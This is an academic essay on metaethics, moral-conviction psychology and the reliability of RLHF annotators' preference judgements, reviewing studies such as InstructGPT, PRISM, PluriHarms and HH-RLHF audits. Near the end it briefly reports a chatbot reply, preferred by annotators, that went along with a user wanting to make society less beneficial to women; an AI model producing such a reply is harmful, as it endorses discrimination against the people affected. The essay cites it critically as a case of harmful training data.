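Some of the evidence on authority comes from reactions to a 2006 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld states' power to decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. How fair people thought the decision was depended mainly on the strength of their moral conviction about assisted suicide, not on how legitimate they had thought the Court beforehand. Researchers later replicated the result with the Court's decision on same-sex marriage. In an experiment, people who read about a legal decision that went against their moral convictions were more likely to steal the pen they had been lent to fill in a questionnaire. People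 with strong moral convictions also hold out against a majority, even in public.

These results correspond to several of the philosophers' marks. Keeping away from opponents resembles the upper steps of Blackburn's staircase, and refusing to compromise resembles Hare's overridingness. Moral convictions also come with stronger emotions, as Stevenson would expect, and one study found a stronger skin conductance response. The results give some support to Björnsson and McPherson's claim that the typical features of a moral judgement reinforce each other, but correlations cannot show that one feature produces another.

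These findings do not decide between expressivism and its rivals. Expressivists can point out that moral conviction predicts voting and activism, and that in three studies a sense of obligation accounted for much of the link between conviction and planned activism. Longitudinal studies and some experiments also find that emotions predict later changes in conviction more reliably than perceptions of harm do. But a cognitivist can reply that emotions may lead people to form moral beliefs, and that people who believe an act is wrong will naturally feel obliged to oppose it.

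The cognitivist can also point out that people regard their moral convictions as objectively true. Across 21 issues, moral conviction correlated .50 with perceived objectivity and .44 with the view that one's position applies to everyone. Conviction accounts for about a quarter of the variation in perceived objectivity (.50 squared). Many people must therefore hold a strong moral conviction without thinking it especially objective, or think a view objective without much moral conviction.

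### Rules, and what would be wrong elsewhere

In an older method, which the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed in the 1970s, researchers ask about the act instead of the attitude. They describe a violation and ask whether it would still be wrong if no rule forbade it, and whether it would be wrong somewhere else. Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2017) give two school examples in *Examining Overlap in Behavioral and Neural Representations of Morals, Facts, and Preferences*. Hitting another child is wrong everywhere, but wearing pyjamas to class is wrong only where the school forbids it. Turiel called the first kind of violation moral and the second conventional. According to Skitka and colleagues, children as young as 39 months can reliably tell the two apart.

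The question about other places differs from a test of universalizability, because for Hare the local law can be one of the relevant features of a case. A driver who thinks that everyone ought to keep to whichever side the law prescribes holds a universalizable view in Hare's sense. But she thinks it fine to drive on the left in Britain and wrong in the United States, so by Turiel's test her view concerns a convention. The test also handles the apostrophe stickler better than most of the philosophers' criteria did, since she would probably admit that leaving out the apostrophe would be no fault in a language that had abolished it.

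In the joke example, Turiel's question about rules would identify the annotators who were only following instructions. A researcher could ask whether writing the joke would still be wrong if the company's guidelines allowed it. An annotator who rejected the joke because her instructions told her to reject demeaning content could say no, but one who disapproves of humiliating a colleague should say yes.

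Psychologists have disputed Turiel's conclusions for decades, and Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, describe the evidence from studies of children as extremely controversial. Theriault and colleagues point out that the method makes moral claims objective by definition, because it counts a violation as moral only if it is wrong everywhere, so it cannot show whether people also have moral attitudes that they think apply only locally. Skitka and colleagues add that the boundary between the moral and the conventional is not always sharp, and that issues can cross it. Attitudes to smoking, for example, have changed over the last 50 or 60 years from a matter of preference to an increasingly moral one, a change that researchers would miss if they sorted acts into fixed categories.

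Goodwin and Darley also distinguish whether a moral standard applies to all cultures (its scope) from whether it is true independently of human minds (its source). Someone can consistently think that a standard has no objective truth and still apply it to everyone. Expressivists hold roughly this position, since a person who disapproves of torture can disapprove of it wherever it happens. So when a child says that hitting is wrong everywhere, her answer is as consistent with expressivism as with the view that there are moral facts.

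### Whether someone who disagrees is mistaken

Goodwin and Darley wanted to measure whether people think of ethical claims as objective. They doubted that asking directly would help, because people could understand the question in many ways, so they asked about disagreement instead. In their first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates rated their agreement with 26 statements and classified each as true, false, or an opinion or attitude. For each student, the experimenters then chose five statements on which she had a strong view, two of them ethical, and told her that another participant had disagreed. She could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, or that she might be mistaken herself.

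Each student's two answers were combined into a score from 1 to 3. A student scored 3, the most objective response, if she called a statement true and thought the person who disagreed was mistaken. She scored 1 if she called it an opinion and thought that neither need be mistaken, and 2 if her answers were mixed. The second experiment, with 71 undergraduates and 5 seminary students, replaced the choice between "true", "false" and "opinion" with a question about whether there could be a correct answer.

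| Kind of statement | Example | Called an opinion (experiment 1) | "No correct answer" (experiment 2) | Average score (experiments 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Boston is further north than Los Angeles | 10% | 11% | 2.91 and 2.70 |
| Ethics | It is bad to rob a bank to pay for a holiday | 62% | 47% | 2.56 and 2.60 |
| Convention | It is wrong to wear pyjamas to a seminar | 44% | 36% | 2.00 and 1.97 |
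| Taste | Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton | 91% | 83% | 1.34 and 1.43 |

On the combined score, the students treated ethical statements as nearly as objective as facts and much more objective than tastes. Weaker feelings about taste did not fully explain this, since students often agreed firmly with a statement about taste and still called it an opinion. When the researchers controlled for how strongly people agreed with the statements, the difference between ethics and convention was no longer statistically significant in the first experiment, though it was in the second. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) reports two later studies with the same broad pattern, in which younger people treated ethical statements as less objective than older people did.

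Ethics looks less objective in the percentages than in the scores, because the students called ethical statements opinions more often than they called conventions opinions. Much of this depends on which statements were used. In the first experiment, 68% called it true that opening fire on a crowd is wrong, but only 2% called it true that abortion is permissible, although on average the students mildly agreed that it is. The scores came only from statements on which a student had a strong view, which probably made ethics look more objective than the full list would have. Only 13 of the 50 students classified all eight ethical statements the same way, so people do not seem to have one general view about whether morality is objective.

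The question about disagreement comes close to Stevenson's demand on other people. A person who calls somebody else mistaken is not content to let both attitudes stand, whereas people who love different singers usually are. In the first experiment, 17 of the 100 responses to ethical statements combined the answer "opinion" with the answer that the other person was surely mistaken. When the second experiment asked about a correct answer instead, only 4 of 152 responses had this form, so some students in the first experiment may have used "opinion" for a claim they took to be true but open to dispute. This explanation is more likely than the inconsistency or confusion that Goodwin and Darley suspected. It is also more likely than the one an expressivist might give, that these students thought there was no fact at issue and still refused to accept the opposite attitude.

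### More like facts or more like preferences

Theriault and colleagues thought earlier researchers had forced people to treat a moral claim as either a fact or a matter of opinion, so they let people rate it as both. Sixty-eight adults recruited online read 24 moral claims, 24 factual claims and 24 claims about preferences. They rated each claim on three scales from 1 to 6, for how much it was about facts, about morals and about preferences.

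| Kind of claim | About facts | About morals | About preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 5.46 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Moral | 2.11 | 4.82 | 4.21 |
| Preference | 1.57 | 1.21 | 5.68 |

People saw moral claims as much closer to preferences than to facts, and this also held for a further set of moral claims from a standard questionnaire. When the researchers accounted for having tested only a sample of possible claims, moral claims were still clearly more preference-like than fact-like. They were also more moral-like than preference-like, but that difference was only just statistically significant.

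The last row matters at least as much for preference data. People thought that moral claims were about preferences, but they did not think that claims about preferences were about morals. A rating of how preference-like a claim is would separate moral claims (average 4.21) from tastes (5.68) poorly, but a rating of how moral it is would separate them well (4.82 for moral claims and 1.21 for tastes). The separation would probably be less clean for the mixed reasons behind a choice between two chatbot answers, because the researchers had refined the claims in pilot studies so that people would recognise the moral ones as moral. The ratings are still consistent with the expressivist's starting point that a moral attitude may be a kind of preference although most preferences are not moral.

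In a second study, 25 people read the same claims in a brain scanner. Theriault and colleagues looked mainly at five regions that are usually more active when people think about what others believe, want or intend. In two of these, both in the middle of the prefrontal cortex, moral claims and preferences produced more activity than facts. In the upper one, activity was higher than for facts by about 1.7 standard deviations for moral claims and 1.4 for preferences, which are very large differences. The difference between moral claims and preferences was small and not statistically significant. The researchers found no region where moral claims and facts both produced more activity than preferences.

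They also compared the pattern of activity within each region, which does not depend on the overall amount. In three of the five regions, a classifier distinguished moral claims from preferences less accurately than from facts. But the three regions outside the prefrontal cortex were more active for moral claims than for facts or preferences (by about 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations compared with preferences), so reading a moral claim is not just like reading a preference.

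Theriault and Young (2018) use these findings to argue against the idea that moral demands feel external because people process them like facts about the world. They acknowledge that some moral claims seem more objective than others. Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2020) published estimates for individual claims. The claim that airlines are irresponsible to risk their passengers' safety scored 3.9 for being about facts and 3.2 for being about preferences, while the claim that nobody should ignore the conditions of Chinese electronics workers scored 3.0 for facts and 3.8 for preferences.

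These studies test something slightly different from expressivism, though they may seem to favour it. Theriault and colleagues count as subjectivists both people who think moral claims are true or false depending on someone's attitudes and people who think moral claims cannot be true or false. Expressivists disagree with the first group. A person who says a moral claim is "about preferences" may mean that it expresses what the speaker favours or that it reports what she favours, and the rating does not distinguish the two. The brain data have a similar limitation. The shared activity almost disappeared as a separate effect once the researchers controlled for how much each claim made people think about mental states, but beliefs, like desires, are mental states. A reader of the claim about airlines may think about what the managers knew, but that does not show whether her own judgement is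 a belief or a desire.

The apparent conflict with Goodwin and Darley arises partly because the studies asked different questions. Goodwin and Darley asked students to choose between truth and opinion, and then whether someone who disagreed with them was mistaken, while Theriault and colleagues asked what a claim was about. A person could consistently say that a claim about torture is about what people should favour and that anyone who favours torture is mistaken. The studies also differed in their participants and in the number and choice of statements. Neither result directly shows what state of mind a moral judgement is.

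### Ordinary opinion about moral truth

Pölzler and Wright (2020) argue in *An empirical argument against moral non-cognitivism* that most earlier studies of perceived objectivity cannot test the psychological part of expressivism. Someone who thinks neither side in a disagreement is wrong may believe that moral questions have no true answers, as non-cognitivists do, or that both sides are right from their own points of view, as subjectivists do. If "opinion" is read as a non-cognitivist answer, Goodwin and Darley's students gave such answers 62% of the time in one experiment and 47% in the other. Pölzler and Wright reject this reading because people also call a claim an "opinion" when they think it is true but are unsure.

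They therefore designed tasks with a separate answer for each theory. *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) describes a version in which people first learn to distinguish a moral judgement from a claim about the nature of morality, and must show that they understand the difference. One task then asks what morality is most like. The options include science or mathematics, religion, social conventions, personal taste, superstition, and exclamations such as "That sucks!", the last of which is close to Ayer's account. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues, but many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends on both their own moral beliefs and their culture's. These participants were closer to subjectivism or relativism than to expressivism. The 2020 study found that most ordinary speakers, after reflecting, did not share the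 non-cognitivist view that moral sentences do not aim to represent how things morally are.

This is the most direct evidence against expressivism in this research, but it depends on Pölzler and Wright's assumption that what a moral sentence means depends on how competent speakers are disposed to use its terms after reflection. An expressivist can answer that people may use a language perfectly well and still misdescribe what their sentences do. Blackburn and Gibbard also allow that moral claims are true in a thin sense, in which calling a claim true just affirms it. They would expect ordinary people to call some moral claims true and to be puzzled when asked whether these claims also match the facts.

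People may also call a moral claim objective to signal that they will not tolerate disagreement about it, as Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Signaling (in)tolerance*. In their studies, people saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, and as having better moral character, but as less morally serious. When asked to give the answers they thought would most impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, participants adjusted their answers about objectivity to suit that person. They did not do so when merely told that such a person would evaluate them. The evidence that people interpret claims of objectivity as intolerant is better than the evidence that people make such claims in order to signal intolerance. If Moss and colleagues are right, a high score on Goodwin and Darley's scale may partly reflect how high a person stands on Blackburn's staircase,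 which an expressivist can easily explain.

### Adding a question to a comparison

All of these methods ask for something that "Which response do you prefer?" leaves out. Suppose that after an annotator picks the polite refusal over the cruel joke, a researcher asks her four further questions:

- How far do your feelings about this choice rest on your beliefs about right and wrong?
- Would it be wrong to write the joke if the company's rules allowed it?
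- Is someone who prefers the joke mistaken?
- How far is your objection about morals, and how far about preferences?

An annotator who had heard the joke before would probably give low answers to the question about right and wrong, say that someone who prefers the joke isn't necessarily mistaken, and call her objection a preference. An annotator who disapproves of humiliating a colleague would probably answer differently. The question about the company's rules is most useful for annotators who were following instructions.

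Even these answers would not show what caused the choice. Skitka and colleagues measure conviction about an issue, and an annotator with a strong conviction about workplace cruelty may still have rejected this particular joke because it was badly written. The researcher could ask annotators to choose between a cruel joke and a kind one that are equally funny, and check whether those with stronger convictions choose the kind joke more consistently. She would also have to allow for annotators without a settled view. Pölzler and Wright warn that some participants may have no definite intuitions about moral truth, and an annotator who has never thought about jokes at work may likewise give an answer only because someone asked.

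## What annotators are asked, and how steadily they answer

Annotators who compare chatbot answers may also lack a settled view. Developers instruct them on what to look for in a response, and sometimes on which consideration should take priority when two conflict.

### What the instructions ask for

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected the human feedback used to train InstructGPT, an early model that follows users' instructions. For each prompt, a contractor scored several outputs from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about each one, and then ranked them all, with ties allowed. The researchers turned each ranking into pairwise comparisons. A ranking of four outputs gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so one decision about what matters most could produce 36 entries in the dataset.

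When the contractors judged the finished models, OpenAI asked them to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A helpful output uses clear language, does not ramble, and answers the question the user meant to ask. A harmless one treats people with kindness and avoids abusive language and bad advice. So the contractors had to weigh style against morality.

OpenAI also told them how to weigh these criteria. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. But contractors could favour a much more helpful output that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as giving legal advice. In borderline cases they had to ask themselves which output they would rather receive "from a customer assistant", which is close to asking what they like.

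OpenAI gave the contractors different priorities while they produced the training data, telling them to put helpfulness to the user above both truthfulness and harmlessness. Under that rule, a contractor who disapproves of humiliating a colleague should have picked the cruel joke over the polite refusal, but when she evaluated the finished model, she should probably have picked the refusal. Her moral attitude could be the same both times, but the reward model learned only from the choices that put helpfulness first.

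One yes-or-no question, listed with others about sexual content, violence and harmful advice, was whether an output "expresses moral judgment". A contractor who answered yes was describing the text, not reporting that she had moral reasons for her ranking. Contractors also marked about 1.1% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as requests for moral judgement. This figure probably understates how often moral considerations were relevant. For example, a request for a cruel joke is a request for creative writing, but an annotator can have moral reasons to prefer one response over another.

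Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes the company's researchers, who wrote in 2022 that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". The researchers did not remove workers for disagreeing with them about these words, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. So an annotator who judged the cruel joke more harmful than the refusal was more likely than an OpenAI contractor to be using her own idea of harm. DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, asked annotators whether responses broke particular rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice, which people can recognise without having any view about whether a chatbot should give it.

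Two later datasets preserve the differences between individuals. PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) contains people's preference scores, on a 100-point scale, for chatbot responses at each turn of a conversation. Its designers wanted feedback from a varied and representative group. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The researchers gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a question about trafficking children as an example of 100, and told people to place the other prompts by their own values and judgement. People rated the user's request alone, without a response.

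A harm rating is not quite a moral judgement, even if the rater uses her own values. The answer to a nurse's question about lethal doses could lead to harm in the wrong hands, but she does nothing wrong by asking. In PluriHarms, people gave higher ratings to prompts that involved direct dangers such as self-harm, crime and harm to children. Psychological and social harm were associated with lower ratings after Li and colleagues controlled for the other features. A request for a cruel joke about a colleague might therefore get a fairly low rating even from people who think writing one is wrong.

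Li and colleagues also asked the raters about their values, including their moral values, and about their education, politics and experience of abuse online. These traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or about 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained about 27%. Most of the variation came from differences between prompts, which limited how much the raters' traits could explain, so the low percentages do not necessarily mean that the ratings reveal little about each person's moral outlook.

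The table sorts these questions by what the annotator has to do. The InstructGPT rows cover different stages of one project, and the same contractor may have seen all of those questions.

| Source | What the annotator had to judge | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training data | Which output is best, with helpfulness first | Quality, under company policy |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Which output is best, with truthfulness and harmlessness usually first | Quality and harm, under company policy |
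| InstructGPT, borderline cases | Which output she would rather receive | Her own liking |
| InstructGPT, toxicity test | How well an output continues a sentence in a respectful, plausible and non-toxic way | Quality against a fixed standard |
| Anthropic, 2022 | How helpful or harmless a response is, as she understands the words | Quality and harm, by her own standard |
| DeepMind, 2022 | Whether a response breaks a given rule | Compliance with a rule |
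| PRISM | How highly she scores a response | Mostly her own liking |
| PluriHarms | How harmful a prompt is | Harm, by her own values |

### Whose judgement a choice expresses

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, each suited to a different question. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, which means that their answers count because of who they are, much as a legislator's vote does.

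| Role | Coyne's sample question | What a sincere answer expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | A belief about what the designers want |
| Evidence about a fact | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | A belief about the output |
| Evidence about a community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | A belief about other people's attitudes |
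| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Her own view of how the system should behave |

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. He quotes its researchers as saying they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also tested candidate annotators by comparing the candidates' rankings with their own, aiming for at least 75% agreement.

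When an annotator applies a company's rule, her choice does not express a moral attitude of her own. Her answer is like the detective's list in Anscombe's example, because it is supposed to match something that already exists, here the company's wishes. If the company permits cruel jokes and she picks the refusal, she has a false belief about the company, and the designers have no reason not to overrule her. But her disapproval of the joke is not a mistake merely because the company permits it.

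An annotator who disapproves of cruelty may gladly follow an instruction to reject demeaning content, and her choice then matches her moral attitude. But she would make the same choice if she thought the instruction silly and wanted to keep her job. Turiel's question about rules would help tell the two cases apart.

Rules also leave room for judgement. OpenAI's contractors, told to use their best judgement, had to decide for themselves whether a joke was only slightly harmful. An annotator's own moral attitudes probably influence her choices most in such cases, although the screening favoured people who agreed with the researchers. Coyne argues that when instructions are unclear, some annotators try to guess the company's policy, others apply an independent standard, and others decide for themselves. His example of unclear instructions is OpenAI's request for helpful, truthful and harmless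 outputs.

An annotator's answer about what her community thinks is also poor evidence of her own moral views. A person who says that most people would find a joke offensive may find it delightful herself. Her answer is like the amoralist's use of "wrong" in inverted commas, which reports what others condemn without condemning it. Developers could still learn what a community disapproves of from a large sample of such answers, if the annotators know their community well.

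The evidence role is harder to describe when the fact in question is moral. Coyne allows that annotators may provide evidence about moral facts. According to expressivists, however, an annotator who calls the joke wrong is expressing disapproval, and the designers learn most directly that she disapproves. Expressivists can still give weight to her disapproval if she is sensible and well informed, and Blackburn would even call her judgement true in his thin sense. So expressivists can accept the evidence role, but they would explain differently why her answer deserves attention.

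Only the authority role asks for an annotator's own view of what the system should do, and even that view may be a matter of taste, just as a voter can oppose a new building because it is ugly. Coyne also requires that annotators in this role be a random or representative sample of the public, and that the company accept their answers as binding to some extent. He finds elements of this role in "jury learning", a 2022 method by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues that models every annotator separately and lets the developer choose which groups decide.

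Coyne recommends dividing annotation into dimensions and choosing the annotators' role in each. Style could be left to the company's judgement, offensiveness to evidence about community standards, and political controversies to representative annotators with real authority. This would help to separate taste from morality, since annotators would no longer judge tone and offensiveness with a single click. But someone would first have to decide which dimensions are moral, and would then face the specification problem. Annotators may also moralise matters that the designers classed as style, as the apostrophe stickler does.

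### Answers that change

Instructions can tell an annotator what to judge, but she may have no view about it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers that were almost unrelated. He inferred that they had no stable attitude to report, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data contain them too. They sort annotators' answers into four kinds:

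- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference about the item and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that she puts together on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.
- A measurement artifact is the result of a fault in the procedure, such as a confusing task or a careless reading.
- A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may not yet be fully settled.

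Ghafouri and colleagues test whether a preference is genuine by looking for inconsistency. Someone with a genuine preference should answer an item similarly on different days and when it is reworded. The researchers acknowledge that this test doesn't detect when annotators interpret a question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may still answer consistently.

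A pair of closely similar prompts counted as inconsistent if the same annotator's scores for them differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. For PRISM, an appendix to the paper applies the same similarity threshold to a larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of which were inconsistent. Nearly all of the original 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the rest, the annotator may have had good reason to score one answer above the other. For PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one request was worse than the other. When Ghafouri and colleagues took this into account, they classed 78 of the 673 (11.6%) as strongly inconsistent.

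The clearest cases of inconsistent scoring are 44 from PRISM, in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues read and classified each case. They selected the cases for their inconsistency, so the 44 do not show how often people scored a repeated item consistently.

| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artifact | Genuine but unsettled | Total |
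|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as greetings and thanks | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Factual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Value-laden | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 44 |

One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues could think of no preference that would explain this, so they classed it as a non-attitude. All 25 non-attitudes concerned generic or factual content. This is partly because the researchers used the label only where they thought nobody could plausibly have a stable preference, and people clearly do have preferences about political and moral questions. The 44 cases therefore do not support the paper's broader claim that these failures are common in the value judgements that matter most for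 alignment. Four value-laden cases are also too few to show that people answer such questions steadily.

In one of those four, a user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and the chatbot gave a neutral answer. The same annotator scored that answer 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time, and call the preference constructed. An expressivist can still say the annotator had stable attitudes. The annotator may approve of both fairness and candour but have no settled way of weighing them, and so score the same answer differently. A new moral attitude can also be stable. Someone who hears of a cruel practice for the first time may condemn it at once and go on condemning it.

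The reworded prompts in PluriHarms come closer to a test of universalizability. Two of them were requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous levels by changing its boron and defeating its safety systems. One person rated one version 100 and the other 0, and about 24% of people rated the two more than 30 points apart. Only 5% did so for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. On Hare's view, a person who judges the reactor prompts differently must point to a relevant difference between them or change one of her ratings. She might point out that one version mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output, which could sound to a layperson like an ordinary aim. In that case she has misunderstood a request, and her principles may be consistent.

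People who rated the worse of two prompts as less harmful are harder to explain. One person gave 100 to a request to describe children tormenting a stray cat, but 6 to a request for a more graphic version with injuries. Reversals of more than 15 points made up 31 of the 392 observations on prompts that differed in this way, or 7.9%. A single researcher decided which prompt in each pair was worse, so some of the 31 may be reasonable disagreements with that researcher.

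### What happens when inconsistent raters are left out

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistency changes the overall result. For each person in PluriHarms, they divided the variation in her ratings of prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the variation expected among prompts drawn at random from all those she rated. A ratio well below 1 suggests that she rates similar prompts alike, and most people's average ratio was below 1. People with lower ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

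The researchers then simulated a small annotation project. They drew five raters for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. In the main text, they report that leaving out the more inconsistent half of the raters changed the label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they report that 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) changed when they used only the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure is close to the two results added together (28 of 150), so 11.3% seems the better estimate for leaving out inconsistent raters.

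The measure is also a doubtful test of whether people have real attitudes. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to contain prompts at every level of harm, so prompts on one theme can deserve very different ratings. Suppose one rater gives a high score to every prompt that mentions children, and another distinguishes between a question about how schools store grades and a request for pupils' personal details. The careful rater's scores vary more within the theme, so she gets the higher ratio and counts as less consistent. People with high ratios might also seem more permissive simply because they give low scores to the harmless prompts.

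### Objections, and the step from ratings to choices

Ghafouri and colleagues reply to several objections, including that careless annotators cause the inconsistencies. They answer that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and perform well on clear items, and vary with the type of content and the wording. Carelessness still seems a natural explanation for a greeting that scored both 10 and 100, and Ghafouri and colleagues admit that they cannot observe what people were thinking.

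Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers cannot remove every error by averaging over many annotators or modelling each annotator's reliability, because some errors are not random. The two reactor prompts, for instance, received average ratings of 80 and 65, and asking more people would not remove a difference that comes from the wording. They also think that developers should treat the four kinds of answer differently, by discarding non-attitudes, asking better questions where people construct preferences, repairing faulty procedures, and training on genuine preferences. But this requires telling the kinds apart, and they concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may look identical in the data.

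They calculate that a project with 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each could check for inconsistent answers by repeating 5% of the items, which would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They accept that human feedback may become less important as developers rely more on synthetic feedback and tasks with checkable answers, but expect it to remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They also accept that nobody yet knows how common these inconsistencies are in other datasets, or whether removing them would improve a reward model.

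Another limitation is that PRISM and PluriHarms contain scores out of 100, whereas reward models usually learn from choices between responses. Suppose an annotator scores everything 30 points lower on Tuesday than on Monday. By Ghafouri and colleagues' measure she is very inconsistent, but on both days she would choose the same response from any pair. Conversely, if she scores two responses 70 and 72 on Monday, and 73 and 71 on Tuesday, her scores are steady but her choice has reversed. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may even choose one option while giving the other the higher number.

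Ghafouri and colleagues could not repeat their test on the more widely used preference datasets, because annotators for those datasets rarely judge the same output twice. Even with repeated judgments, a changed choice would not always indicate a non-attitude. An annotator who picks the refusal 75% of the time has a weak preference for it, although she will often contradict herself. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be defensible, but they want to distinguish it from cases where no preference exists or where the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which response came first.

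The wording of the question may matter too. In a survey of 15 people, Ghafouri and colleagues treated "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?" as two ways of asking the same thing. For an expressivist, they can be different questions, because the annotator who laughs at the cruel joke but disapproves of it may like the joke more and still, all things considered, prefer the refusal.

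### Beliefs about the system

Annotators' choices may also depend on what they believe about the system they are helping to train. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but the long one is better if it makes mistakes. Two annotators who both want the car to arrive safely may choose differently because one trusts its driving more.

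Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare pairs of simulated driving videos. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and both obeyed the law. Before the comparisons, some participants watched a video in which the car drove well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. After checking for attention and equalising the group sizes, the researchers analysed 46 people in each group, using only the answers given with extreme confidence.

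People who had seen the car crash chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious about 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. The experiment is good evidence that the two videos had different effects. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so it does not show whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them bolder, or both.

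Nobody in the experiment compared chatbot answers, but a similar belief could affect such comparisons. Suppose two annotators agree that it is wrong to humiliate a colleague and fine to tease a friend who enjoys it. Both see a request for a joke that could be meant for either purpose. One believes that the chatbot will learn to tell the two situations apart, and picks the joke. The other believes that it will learn to write cruel jokes for anyone who asks, and picks the refusal. The dataset records opposite preferences, although the two annotators disagree only about what the chatbot will learn.

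## What audits of preference datasets find

Researchers working from a finished preference dataset usually cannot ask the annotators what they believed or felt, but they can look for features that are more common in the responses the annotators chose. Several teams have audited datasets this way. Much of what they found concerns layout, tone and how fully a response answers the question, but moral attitudes could explain some of the preferences, such as the one for refusals of harmful requests.

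### What the conversations are about

For *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for papers on "human value", assigned each paper a value according to its main theme, and grouped the values into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, the dataset Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Each text is a conversation between a user and a chatbot. All five researchers first labelled the same 200 texts to check that they understood the categories alike. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

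| Category | Texts | Share | What the user wants in one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 2,403 | 36.96% | The nearest place to get a flu vaccination |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 30.75% | Which branch of the military has the most personnel |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.52% | To rob his dentist |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.61% | To make society less beneficial to women |
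| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.09% | To feel more comfortable around people |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.94% | To lose ten pounds quickly |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.12% | To buy a slave |

The examples suggest that the label mostly follows the user's request. The flu conversation counts as information seeking because the user wants information. An annotator comparing two answers might have picked the one with an address, the politer one, or the one that did not mislead a sick person, and the label would be the same each time. The conversation about buying a slave counts under justice and rights, although the chatbot's whole reply is "Are you sure you want to do that?"

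One user wanted society to be less beneficial to women, and the reply went along with him and suggested redefining the word "woman". Annotators chose this reply over another, and Obi and colleagues cite that as an unethical choice that could do harm in training. They still count the conversation under civility and tolerance, so the label cannot mean that the annotator approved of civility or chose the civil reply.

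Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on their hand labels and used it to label all 338,704 texts in HH-RLHF, counting chosen and rejected responses as separate texts. When they checked 500 of its labels by hand, 84% were right. The categories had almost identical shares in the chosen and rejected texts. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, information seeking 31.71% and 31.82%, and justice and rights 1.76% of both. If these categories captured why one response was chosen over another, we would expect the shares to differ.

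The most likely reason they don't is that the two texts in a pair contain the same conversation and differ only in the chatbot's last reply. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text, so in a long conversation it may not have reached the reply the annotator judged.

Obi and colleagues also applied the classifier to two other datasets, where wisdom and knowledge made up 78.17% and 66.56% of the texts. These figures are even weaker evidence about preferences. The researchers took the first answer in each pair from OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, whether or not it had won, and the Alpaca GPT-4 data paired each instruction with a single output, so there was no choice to analyse.

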